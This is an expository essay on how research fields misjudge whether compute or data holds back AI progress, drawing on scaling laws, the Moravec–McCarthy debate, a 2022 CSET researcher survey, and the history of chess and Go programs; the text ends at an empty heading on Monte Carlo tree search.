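# How research fields misjudge whether compute or data is holding them back

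## What it means for compute or data to limit a field

In machine learning, a program learns a skill from examples or practice instead of following rules that a programmer writes down. How well it does depends on the method, the amount of calculation available (compute) and the examples it learns from (data). To get better results, researchers have to decide which of these to spend money and time on. They often decide by giving their current programs somewhat more compute or data and checking whether the results improve. If the results barely improve, it seems to follow that they weren't short of whichever one they added.

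Evidence that a field's current methods don't gain from more compute or data doesn't show that the field can't, because someone may find, or may have already found and set aside, a method that does. This has happened several times in the history of AI. Forecasters who accept a field's own judgment about its limits may therefore expect progress to slow when it is about to speed up. The mistake also matters for laws that impose duties above a set amount of training compute, called a compute threshold, because it is important to know how much ability that amount can produce.

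### Training, learning curves and scaling laws

Training a system means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. Training uses compute, and the trained system uses more, called inference compute, whenever it answers or acts. Researchers count data in whatever unit suits the task, such as labelled photographs, recorded games or words of text.

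A learning curve plots error or performance against the amount of training data or compute. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, trace the idea to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 described how many repetitions a person needs to memorise longer and longer strings of meaningless syllables. Machine-learning researchers usually want to know instead how well a system does on examples it has never seen, so they train the same method on, say, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples, test each result on fresh ones, and average over many training sets of each size.

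Many of these curves follow a power law:

error = c + a × D^(−b)

Here D is the number of training examples, a sets the starting height, and c is a floor that the error approaches and never passes. The power b is the scaling exponent, which governs how fast the error falls. With b = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in data divides the error above the floor by 10. With b = 0.2 it divides it by only about 2.5. A formula of this kind, fitted to measurements of data, compute or model size, is a scaling law. Drawn on logarithmic axes, a power law with no floor is a straight line, and a floor bends the line towards the horizontal. Once the curve has flattened so far that more data brings almost nothing, the method has reached saturation. (Some curves behave worse than this. Viering and Loog describe cases in which extra data makes a method less accurate, and they find no single formula that fits all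 learners.)

In *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, Novikov (2026) derives a power law from a simple model in which a learner meets situations one at a time and masters each on meeting it. If all situations are equally common, the error falls exponentially and learning is soon over. If a few are common and a great many are rare, the learner masters the common ones early but keeps meeting rarer ones for a very long time, so the error falls as a power law. Novikov notes that for neural networks, the exponents have held steady while data, model size and compute varied by five to six orders of magnitude.

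Novikov also distinguishes two lower limits on error. The Bayes risk is the lowest error that any method can attain, and it depends only on the problem. The second limit is the lowest error attainable within a given class of methods. A researcher cannot tell from one flat error curve which limit it has reached.

### Two returns to the same resource

Write the error as a function E(m, C, D) of the method m, the compute C and the data D. If the field keeps its current method m₀ and multiplies its data by k, the return is

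E(m₀, C, D) − E(m₀, C, kD).

Now let the method change as well, with m ranging over everything that people could build with the knowledge of the day. The return under the best attainable method is

[lowest E(m, C, D) over all m] − [lowest E(m, C, kD) over all m].

The same two expressions apply to compute. The return can be close to zero under the current method but large under the best attainable one, because the best method for D examples may not be the best for kD. A field's latent scalability is the gains that an attainable method could deliver but current practice does not.

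Ordinary measurements capture only the return under the current method. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, writes that an algorithm's scalability is usually understood as the rate at which its performance improves with the resources available. She judged that the return to additional parameters was falling in many subfields, and cited two image classifiers. Inception V4 had almost twice as many parameters as Inception V3 (41.1 million against 21.8 million), but its accuracy on the standard ImageNet test was only 80 percent, against 78.8 for V3. The figures were correct for that family of networks, but larger networks of a different design, trained on far more images, have since passed 90 percent.

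Economists have worked on the same problem under the name of the binding constraint, the input whose increase would improve results most, given everything else in place. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, start from a puzzle. Average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010, and incomes did not, on average, rise with it. Part of the trouble was that many of the schools taught very little. But Santos and Hani also stress that skills bind only when they are scarcer than the other inputs a firm needs in order to use them. They list four signs of a binding input:

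1. its price is high;
2. investment and growth move when its supply changes;
3. firms go to some trouble to get round the shortage;
4. activities that need little of it thrive, while activities that need a lot are rare.

The inference about AI programs relies on the supply test alone and applies it only to methods already in use. The last sign on the list suggests why that is risky. In *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, Hahn relates how the economist Ricardo Hausmann illustrated it with the Sahara, where camels are common and hippopotamuses are not, which suggests that water limits animal life there. Dani Rodrik concluded that asking successful firms about their main problems may mislead, since the firms that survive are, like camels, the ones that can cope with the shortage. Hahn was less sure, because camels probably do worry about water, and proposed separating the constraints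 that hold back existing firms from those that prevent new ones from emerging. The same distinction applies to research methods. A field short of data fills up with methods that need little of it, and their users will truthfully report that more data would not help them much.

### Two curves that cross

Some invented numbers make the point exact. Suppose a field has two methods for the same task, with these errors after training on D examples:

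- Method A: 0.20 + D^(−0.5)
- Method B: 1.5 × D^(−0.2)

| Training examples | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.232 | 0.377 |
| 10,000 | 0.210 | 0.238 |
| 20,000 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| 100,000 | 0.203 | 0.150 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.201 | 0.095 |

With 10,000 examples, method A has an error of 0.210 and method B has an error of 0.238. If a researcher using A then tests whether data is the problem by collecting 100 times as much, at great expense, A's error falls by 0.009. B's would have fallen to about 0.095. The two error curves cross near 20,000 examples. This point is called the crossover, the scale at which a method that was worse at smaller scales becomes the better one. A field whose data sets are all below the crossover will have good evidence for picking A, and will conclude from A's curve that data is not holding it back.

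A laboratory that carefully varies one thing at a time will reject a change in data and a change in method that work well together. Changing only the data lowers the error by 0.009, and changing only the method, at 10,000 examples, raises it by 0.028. Changing both lowers it by 0.115.

B's advantage over A also varies with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses the value of a better method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance, and treats that factor as a function of the compute used. The same measure can be applied to data. B needs about 18,600 examples to match what A achieves with 10,000, so its gain is roughly 0.54, which is a loss. To match A at a million examples, B needs only about 23,100, a gain of 43. For errors below 0.20 the gain is undefined, because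 A never reaches them. A change of method whose gain varies with scale is a scale-dependent improvement. The paper reports a real example, in which the advantage of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM network grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the error target was tightened.

The shapes of A and B come from textbook statistics. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) compares rigid methods, which assume in advance what form the answer takes, with flexible methods, which do not. A rigid method might assume that a straight line separates two classes. It needs few examples, but if the true boundary is curved, it settles on a wrong answer no matter how many it gets. This error is called bias. A flexible method eventually approaches the right answer, but until the sample is very large, its result depends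 too much on which examples it was given. This is called variance. On small samples, the rigid method can be more accurate even when its assumption is false.

Geman and colleagues then applied this to the neural networks of their day. They judged these flexible learners "largely inadequate" for hard problems of machine perception. Faster or parallel hardware would not help, they argued, because the shortage was of examples, and for a task such as reading any unambiguous handwritten character, a large enough training set "exists only in theory". They did see exceptions such as lending, where a flexible method made sense because lenders had records of many thousands of loans described by only 20 or so variables. Their mathematics was correct, but they misjudged how many examples would be enough and how many people could ever collect. Neural networks trained on very large data sets have since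 become the dominant method in vision and speech recognition. Their advice to build suitable biases into the network has held up better, since convolution, which processes every patch of an image in the same way, is one such bias and is still in use.

### Three errors and a correct diagnosis

When a field wrongly concludes that more would not help, one of three things has gone wrong, and they deserve different amounts of blame.

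In cases of *untried scale*, the existing method would have improved with more data or compute, but nobody tried it. For example, a field that already uses B might stop at 10,000 examples because that is what everyone has, and assume that more would not improve results, a mistake that one larger run would correct.

In the *overlooked method* case, an attainable method would have gained from more compute or data, but the field wasn't using it. The worked example is such a case. Running A on more data won't expose the error, so someone has to keep working on B while it still performs worse than A.

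In some cases, more compute or data helped a later method that was out of reach at the time. Hooker gives the example of Charles Babbage, who designed a general programmable machine in 1837 but could not get parts made precisely enough. Suitable electronic technology arrived only around the Second World War. A critic in 1850 who saw no use for a million calculations a second would have been right about every method then available, even though later methods did use that speed.

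When a field says more compute or data would not help, it has misdiagnosed its problem in the strict sense only if it had not tried the larger scale or had overlooked an available method. If the method it needed was out of reach, the claim was true at the time, and it becomes an error when someone treats it as a forecast.

In these definitions, "attainable" describes the method, not the resource. Hooker recounts that by 1989 researchers had both convolutional networks and backpropagation, the standard procedure for training them, yet deep networks took some three decades to gain wide acceptance after most of the components were in place. Nobody in 1989 could buy the compute that such networks needed. Even so, the claim that more compute would be useless was doubtful, because a method that might have used it had already been published.

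The line between a method that a field overlooked and one that was out of reach is blurred, because extra compute helps only when several other things are right. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay drawing on practical experience of training models, lists them: the training objective, the structure of the data, a network through which signals pass stably, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and the engineering. Several of the necessary pieces came late, and the essay argues that most attempts to scale fail. A historian therefore has to ask how many pieces a method lacked and how much work it would have taken to supply them.

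The diagnosis can also be right. Suppose the task is to sort items into two classes, and a fifth of the labels in both the training and test sets are wrong at random. The Bayes risk is then 0.20, so method B cannot exist, and the same curve for A now supports a true conclusion. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* describes real data of this sort, in which there is no more structure to learn or noise hides what remains. A field may also be right to look elsewhere when more data would help a little but some other input would help more.

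### Why the error can sustain itself

Fields choose methods by how well they work with the data and compute currently available. Viering and Loog count more than 2,000 benchmark data sets created in 20 years, and competitions on them usually rank methods by a single score, although sample size can strongly affect the ranking. In the invented example, A wins every fair contest at 10,000 examples. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* explains that assumptions built in by hand speed up learning when data and compute are scarce but get in the way later. Small contests therefore tend to favour the methods that will saturate early.

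Researchers then choose problems that suit their methods. Those who use A work on tasks that A can manage, and they set aside tasks that would need B because they consider them premature. Few people will pay to collect a million examples that no current method can use. Without that data set, nobody can run the experiment that would show the mistake.

Hooker's "hardware lottery" is one account of how compute can limit a field. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Deep networks lost for decades because they need enormous numbers of multiplications done in parallel, and the general-purpose processors of the time were badly suited to that. This changed in the 2000s, when researchers repurposed graphics chips made for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network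 that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

The hardware lottery continues. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for Transformers may lead developers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which produces a passage by refining it from noise. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds, following the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, that the dominant paradigm also shapes the new tools. Hooker admits that the claim that hardware affects which ideas succeed is hard to test, because it is difficult to know how an idea would have done on hardware that nobody built.

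Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) blames researchers' time horizon. Most AI research, Sutton writes, has proceeded "as if the computation available to the agent were constant". That is nearly true within a single project, where building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to do better, but compute becomes much cheaper over a slightly longer period. Sutton describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers build in what they know, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, large-scale search and learning. Critics dispute how far the pattern extends.

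A researcher persuaded by Sutton would ask how each method would perform with a thousand times the compute. But Hooker's argument implies that a good method could fail that test if the added compute came from chips designed for a competing method.

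## What researchers have said was holding them back

Researchers in artificial intelligence have offered opinions on what limits them since the field was named in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955). In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But they thought the main obstacle was "not lack of machine capacity, but our inability to write programs" that made full use of the machines they had.

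John McCarthy, who founded the AI laboratory at Stanford, held much the same opinion half a century later. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he thought that machines from three decades earlier had been fast enough for intelligence, "if only we knew how to program them". He acknowledged that some people thought AI needed much faster computers as well as new ideas.

McCarthy wrote that whenever people outperform computers at a task, or computers need a lot of calculation to keep up with people, the programmers must lack understanding of how to do the task efficiently. That reasoning implies the field was short of ideas whether a program failed or succeeded by heavy calculation, as chess programs did, so it is hard to see what result could have changed his mind. His claim may be true of efficiency, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a faster computer would improve next year's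 results.

McCarthy's claim also covers every possible program, including ones nobody knows how to write. The programs people have since learned to write need far more compute than he thought necessary. In 2007 he observed that programs did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading. Language models now learn mainly from text, and a small one, with a billion parameters, performs about two billion operations for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. A typical computer in AI research in 1977, doing a million operations a second, would take more than half an hour per token. Someone may yet find a program that needs far less compute, but until then the claim that the old machines were fast enough remains a conjecture.

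### Knowledge as the shortage

Edward Feigenbaum, a colleague of McCarthy's at Stanford, made a different diagnosis, which he supported with working programs. Feigenbaum (1977) argued in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* that a program's ability to solve problems comes mainly from its specialist knowledge, and only "very secondarily" from its method of inference. Programs therefore had to be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor".

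One of his examples was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Engineers worked with an expert physiologist and 100 selected cases to derive 55 rules of the form "if these measurements, then this finding". They reused the inference method from MYCIN, an earlier program for infectious diseases, and replaced its medical rules with the new ones. On 150 other cases, PUFF agreed with human diagnoses about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely the severity had to match. The work took less than 50 hours with the expert and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering.

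This is decent evidence that knowledge mattered more than inference methods, since the engineers kept the method and changed the knowledge. Feigenbaum did not vary compute, so it isn't evidence about compute. The result also depends on how the engineers got the knowledge. Feigenbaum observed that experts know more than they are aware of knowing, so an engineer who interviews them has to extract their knowledge case by case, which makes it scarce. A program that learned from patients' records instead would have needed many more cases and much more calculation, and its makers would have reported a shortage of data or compute.

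### Thirty years at a million instructions a second

Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose doctoral adviser was McCarthy, came to the opposite conclusion by trying to make computers see. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled working on simple stereo vision in the early 1970s with a PDP-10, a mainframe that ran at just under a million instructions a second (1 MIPS) and was far too slow to do even this simple task in real time. As Moravec remembered it, McCarthy thought that existing computers were sufficient and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

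The case for a shortage is easiest to make for perception. Eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second, as Moravec pointed out in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000). A 1-MIPS machine that had to keep up would have no more than about one instruction to spend on each byte. Moravec allowed that the belief in sufficient hardware could seem plausible for reasoning, but called it "preposterous for sensing". Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the shortfall. The human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. (He went on to extrapolate to the whole brain, and to a date for machines as capable as people.)

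Moravec had set out an early version of the argument in a 1976 essay, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*. McCarthy (1976) replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also believed the computers of 1976 could reach that level if people programmed them well enough.

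McCarthy was very probably right about the ideas of 1976. Running that year's programs a billion times faster would not have produced a human-level mind. But his two claims cover the methods researchers already had and the best methods imaginable, not the methods they would have developed on faster machines. Moravec did consider those. He imagined wiring together a million of the new single-chip computers, at a cost of a few billion dollars, and using them to evolve the algorithms.

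No such machine appeared. Moravec wrote that the power available to an individual AI program hardly changed from 1960 to 1990, although computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. He gave the prices and speeds in the 1998 paper and in *Power and Presence* (1998), which summarizes a chapter of his book.

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
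| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1,000,000 | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX minicomputer | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

As computers got cheaper, AI researchers spent less on each one. Military funding fell after the Vietnam War, and when it returned in the early 1980s, more research groups were sharing it. Researchers also preferred having their own workstations to waiting for a turn on a shared mainframe. Around 1990, prices could not fall much further, and the speed of the computers they used began to double every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years, programs began to read printed text and recognise speech, and robots drove themselves across the country. Moravec noted a few exceptions to the freeze in computing power, including chess, oil exploration and intelligence gathering,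 where researchers had access to the largest computers throughout.

The figures are Moravec's round numbers, and his two accounts don't quite agree. For instance, *Power and Presence* gives the cost of mid-1960s machines as $10 million. A bigger problem is that the figures measure speed, while total compute also depends on how long a machine runs. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP settled a sixty-year-old conjecture in algebra after five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken nearly five years, or several weeks on a few dozen workstations if the work could be divided evenly among them. Moravec had run learning programs on a few dozen machines for weeks over the holidays. The freeze in computer speed therefore limited robots, which have to react at once, much more than programs that could run overnight.

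It is also unclear how much of the progress after 1990 came from faster machines. By then researchers also had better learning methods and more recorded examples, and Moravec's history covers only one period of stagnation followed by one of growth, which is not enough to separate the effects of these causes.

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec wrote that many early AI researchers had suspected their machines were much too small. He thought they had since stopped discussing it, partly from wishful thinking, partly because they could do nothing about it, and partly because they feared that admitting it would make AI look impractical and lose them funding. If he was right, researchers' silence about compute in the 1970s is poor evidence of what they privately believed. Moravec was not neutral, though, because he wanted bigger machines for his own robots.

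### Hanson's objections

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whose computer was supposed to set the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI a great deal by dismissing most of the field and buying supercomputers for the few who stayed, and Hanson asked whether Moravec favoured that. If it was the fastest machine available to any AI researcher, Moravec needed to show how fast that machine was between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, computers built from thousands of small processors, before 1990.

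Moravec replied that AI had so little computing power mainly because it lacked money, and only in small part because of McCarthy's attitude, which had been passed on to generations of students. The few million dollars spent on AI computers over the decades, even pooled, would not have bought one serious supercomputer. Most supercomputers went to nuclear weapons laboratories and codebreakers. Robotics groups tried to build cheap special-purpose machines for vision, but these took about five years to get working, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less.

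The Connection Machine was a large example of such an effort. Several AI laboratories received the CM-2, a model with 4,096 processors, and by Moravec's account hardly used it. In 1992 he spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, the manufacturer, trying to run his robot-mapping program on one. The program had to keep lining up two grids, which required constant communication between processors over slow connections. He tried half a dozen arrangements and never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work, twice what the workstation on his desk could do.

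According to Moravec, those machines sat idle because AI researchers' programs couldn't use compute in that form, which is an instance of what Hooker calls the hardware lottery. Moravec described one program in detail and reported that other users had the same experience. An outsider who saw the idle machines might instead have concluded that the researchers didn't need more compute.

Moravec calculated that concentrating resources by moving equipment from 99 percent of AI sites to the remaining 1 percent would have made each remaining site's computer 100 times as powerful, equivalent to about seven years of hardware progress. But he thought the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson replied that the remaining sites would still have been better off, because a tenth of the money divided among a hundredth of the people would have given each ten times as much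 as before. By Moravec's logic, this should have sped up progress, and the same logic applied in 1998.

Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers got enormous computing power overnight. He offered a simple model in which a researcher and a 100-MIPS workstation each cost $100,000 a year, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS.

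| Researchers | Power of each one's computer, relative to the first row | Year in which the power suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

The model understates the gain from firing people, because their salaries could buy computers too. With half the researchers gone, the same budget would triple rather than double the computing power available to each of the others. Moravec's real objection to the last row was that many contributions depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", and ten people could not do enough trial and error in 14 years.

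Hanson answered that this was only the start of a model, which still needed what economists call a production function, a formula for how the rate of successful trials depends on the number of researchers and the power of their machines. Without one, nobody could work out the best plan. For example, if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

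A simple production function shows that Moravec could have rejected the firing plan without giving up his main claim. Suppose N researchers, each with a computer of power M, make useful discoveries at a rate proportional to N^α × M^β. If total computing power is fixed, keeping one researcher in 100 makes M 100 times larger and multiplies the rate by 100^(β − α). With α = 0.8 and β = 0.3, the rate falls to a tenth. But if everyone keeps their job and hardware improves 1,000-fold, which takes ten years at one doubling a year, the rate rises almost eightfold. In this example, growing compute speeds up the field considerably, but concentrating it would still be a bad idea. The exponents are invented, however, and Moravec had no estimate of the real ones, so he had shown that his position was coherent but not that it was true.

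Hanson's other objection is harder to answer. Moravec's examples of fields that had kept pace with hardware were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. According to Hanson, many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they believed that processor speed limited them. They instead chose fields they thought were limited by how much their programs knew, and they attributed slow progress there to the huge amount of knowledge still to be encoded. Hanson asked what reason there was to think that the fields they chose were also short of compute, when the people working in them thought otherwise.

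Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reach intelligence by copying only the conscious part of human thought. Most of what people know how to do is unconscious, he wrote, and reproducing it would take trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether Moravec therefore accepted that faster hardware might not help gather that knowledge any faster. Moravec didn't answer the question, but repeated his belief that computer power determined the pace of progress under current circumstances.

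Two examples in his own paper suggest a better reply, that a field may report a shortage of knowledge when it lacks the compute to learn that knowledge from data. In the late 1980s, when widely available computers reached about 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Programs running above 100 MIPS could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best of their successors learned everything that way. Speech recognition went through a similar change, and Sphinx II, which Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers. In both cases, researchers had to put the knowledge in themselves until they had enough compute for programs to learn it.

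But reading text and recognising speech were on Hanson's list of fields that everyone already thought were short of compute. In 1998 nobody could point to a similar result in the fields he was asking about, but language models have since provided one. They learn medical and everyday knowledge from text, without engineers writing the rules, and training them takes far more compute than any AI researcher had in 1998. Building them also required new kinds of network and a great deal of digital text, so McCarthy was right that the field needed new ideas.

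### A survey of 533 researchers

In June and July 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, asked AI researchers across the United States what was holding them back. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team collected 27,172 email addresses of people at American institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. Most were academics, so the team added 3,894 people in industry, found through LinkedIn. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, a response rate of about 1.7 percent.

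With so few replies, the percentages could be noticeably off if people with strong views on compute were more or less likely to answer than others. CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the project's public repository, mentions another 47 answers collected through the team's contacts. Adding them changed none of the main results, but 47 more volunteers can't correct for any bias caused by some 30,000 people not replying.

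Most respondents did not put compute first. Ninety percent said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. These answers are limited evidence of what held projects back, because an input can be essential without being scarce. Respondents were also asked what they would pay for first if their project's budget doubled, which comes closer to identifying the main constraint. Fifty-two percent would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, roughly a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

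The team also asked how often shortages had changed people's plans over the previous two years. Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute, and 43 percent had never rejected one for lack of compute. But the compute shortage wasn't minor, since 76 percent had at least sometimes revised a project because of it.

Respondents expected what drives progress in AI as a whole to be different in the next ten years than in the last ten. The table gives the share who strongly agreed that each factor had driven progress or would drive it.

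| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Only the changes for compute and algorithms were statistically significant. Respondents gave compute the most credit for past progress but expected algorithms to matter more from then on. CSET's longer report on the survey, quoted in the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's commentary *The AI innovation race*, suggests this may reflect "the researchers' own interests rather than a developing trend", since researchers tend to find progress through sheer compute less interesting than progress through their own ingenuity. The survey closed a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies have since spent far more on compute for training, although algorithms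 have also improved. The decade that respondents were asked to predict has almost six years left.

Academics and people in industry gave surprisingly similar answers. Academics had spent less money than people in industry on their most compute-intensive project but reported about as many GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour), possibly because they used cheaper chips. They more often said that their needs had grown faster than their access, but they were not significantly more worried about the future.

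Answers differed more by how much compute people already used. Heavy users worried more about running short, changed their plans for lack of compute more often, and were more likely to think that compute would drive progress in the coming decade. Academics who used a lot of compute were the most worried group. Gelles and colleagues suggest self-selection as one explanation, since people who choose areas or methods that need heavy computing then feel the shortage. Heavy users may also know more about the returns to compute, because they have seen what their methods do with more of it, while people whose methods have already plateaued have seen no gain.

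In AIhub's interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita explain why academics were not very concerned about compute. They say that those without much compute already do without it by choosing subfields and projects that don't require it. One survey respondent described doing this deliberately and said there were "several lifetimes worth of projects" in such areas.

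When researchers choose projects that fit the compute they have, they hide the evidence of a shortage. A researcher might have ten ideas, six of which need more compute than the laboratory owns, then start on one of the other four and finish it without trouble. If asked later how often a lack of compute had forced a change of plan, the researcher might mention some of the six, if those had become proposals. Someone who had moved years earlier into a subfield that needs less compute could truthfully answer "never", because they would not have had the six ideas.

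People can also choose projects to suit their data and colleagues, so this doesn't fully explain why respondents complained more about those than about compute. A shortage of compute may be easier to foresee, because a researcher can usually estimate a project's GPU-hours before starting, whereas problems with a data set often appear halfway through.

The survey also counts each researcher equally, however much their work advances the field. Micah Musser, lead author of the longer report, defended this in *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT* (The Hill, 2023). He argued that charts of exploding compute use draw on a database of "notable" models, and that about 75 percent of the 25 most recent entries were language models, which most AI researchers do not work on. This is a fair point about what most researchers need, but Hanson's question to Moravec, whether the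 typical computer or the largest one sets the pace, applies here too. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute was holding back progress towards more general models, but say that this affected only a small minority of researchers. If that minority produces most of the advances, compute can limit the field even when most researchers feel no shortage.

A government deciding how to help researchers in general is right to ask what most of them think. The United States was considering a national AI research resource costing $2.25 billion, and CSET warned that large-scale public computing could widen the gap between researchers, since those most eager for more compute already used the most. Their answers are much less useful for predicting what AI could do with more compute. Respondents could report what they had bought, dropped or revised, but not how well an untried method would have performed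 at a larger scale than they had reached.

The wording of the question matters too. Gelles and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked experts what would happen if researchers had unlimited compute. A majority predicted that progress would increase by 50 percent or more. They were guessing, since none of them had had unlimited compute, but at least their guesses were about a change in the supply of compute and not about their current projects.

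## Game-playing programs measured against their hardware

Anyone can measure how much a game-playing program gains from more compute by having two copies play each other a thousand times, with one copy given twice as long to think. The Elo scale, which chess players use for their ratings, expresses such results in common units. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

### Chess

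In 1982, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories tested how search depth affected the strength of Belle, a chess computer whose special circuits examined 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. He matched versions of Belle that differed only in how many plies they looked ahead (a ply is one move by one player). *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that each extra ply between three and eight added an average of 246 rating points, compared with 217 in a second experiment that went up to nine plies.

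This evidence was weaker than it looked, because Thompson's matches had only 20 games each and Heinz estimated that at least 1,000 were needed to detect diminishing returns. Heinz therefore ran 17,150 games with Fritz 6, a strong commercial program, at depths of 5 to 12 plies. The deeper-searching version kept winning its matches, but as depth increased it won fewer games and drew more. Returns to search diminished, though at depths well beyond those of the early programs.

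Many early researchers did not want to use compute this way. Feng-hsiung Hsu helped build Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he wrote that many of the field's pioneers came from psychology or AI and thought a program should examine only lines of play that made sense by human reasoning. This approach, selective search, dominated from the late 1940s to the late 1970s. By Hsu's account, it never produced a program better than a keen tournament player, rated between 1400 and 1600.

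Then David Slate and Larry Atkins at Northwestern University wrote a program that examined every legal move to a certain depth, which Hsu calls brute force. They thought it played at about the same level as the selective programs. When they moved it to a supercomputer, it won a tournament among players rated between 1800 and 2000. Hsu's central point is that programs got measurably stronger with more processing power "once the switch to brute force had been made". Someone who had tested faster hardware on the older programs might well have concluded that chess was not short of compute. (Hsu had made his career in brute force, so he was hardly neutral about its rivals.)

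### Why faster processors did little for Go before 2006

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They try to surround territory and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. A player has about 200 possible moves at each turn, compared with fewer than 40 in chess.

Looking ahead takes a lot of compute because there are many possible moves. Chess programs save time with alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining a move as soon as another is certain to be better. Hsu estimates that this reduces the effective number of choices to about its square root, or roughly 6 in chess and 14 in Go. Searching one more ply therefore takes about 6 times the compute in chess and 14 times in Go. If processors double in speed every two years, each extra ply requires a wait of about five years in chess and almost eight in Go.

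Judging the positions at the end of the search was a worse problem. In chess, the total value of each side's pieces gives a fair estimate of who is ahead. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go*, call such simple measures "next to worthless" in Go. A stone's value depends on whether the opponent can eventually capture it, which may take dozens of moves to settle. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, the best hand-written formulas were only as accurate as a beginner's judgment. Searching deeper with such a poor formula mostly produces more misjudged positions.

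Go programmers put their effort into knowledge instead. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, by Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, describes a typical program of the time as having several thousand hand-made patterns of stones, rules for recognising safe groups, special searches for captures, and a shallow, highly selective search of the whole board. Expert players spent years entering some of the pattern collections.

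These programs did improve. In yearly exhibition matches against strong young players, a program first won with a 17-stone handicap (17 free moves at the start) in 1991, and with 11 stones in 1997. By 2000 none had won with nine, the largest handicap in normal use. Faster computers helped somewhat, because they left time for more of the special searches. But the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* says progress had slowed by 2006, and faster processors did not help because the best programs' algorithms "did not scale well, if at all". A Go programmer who said in 2005 that a faster computer would make little difference was right about the leading programs at the time.

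### Monte Carlo tree search

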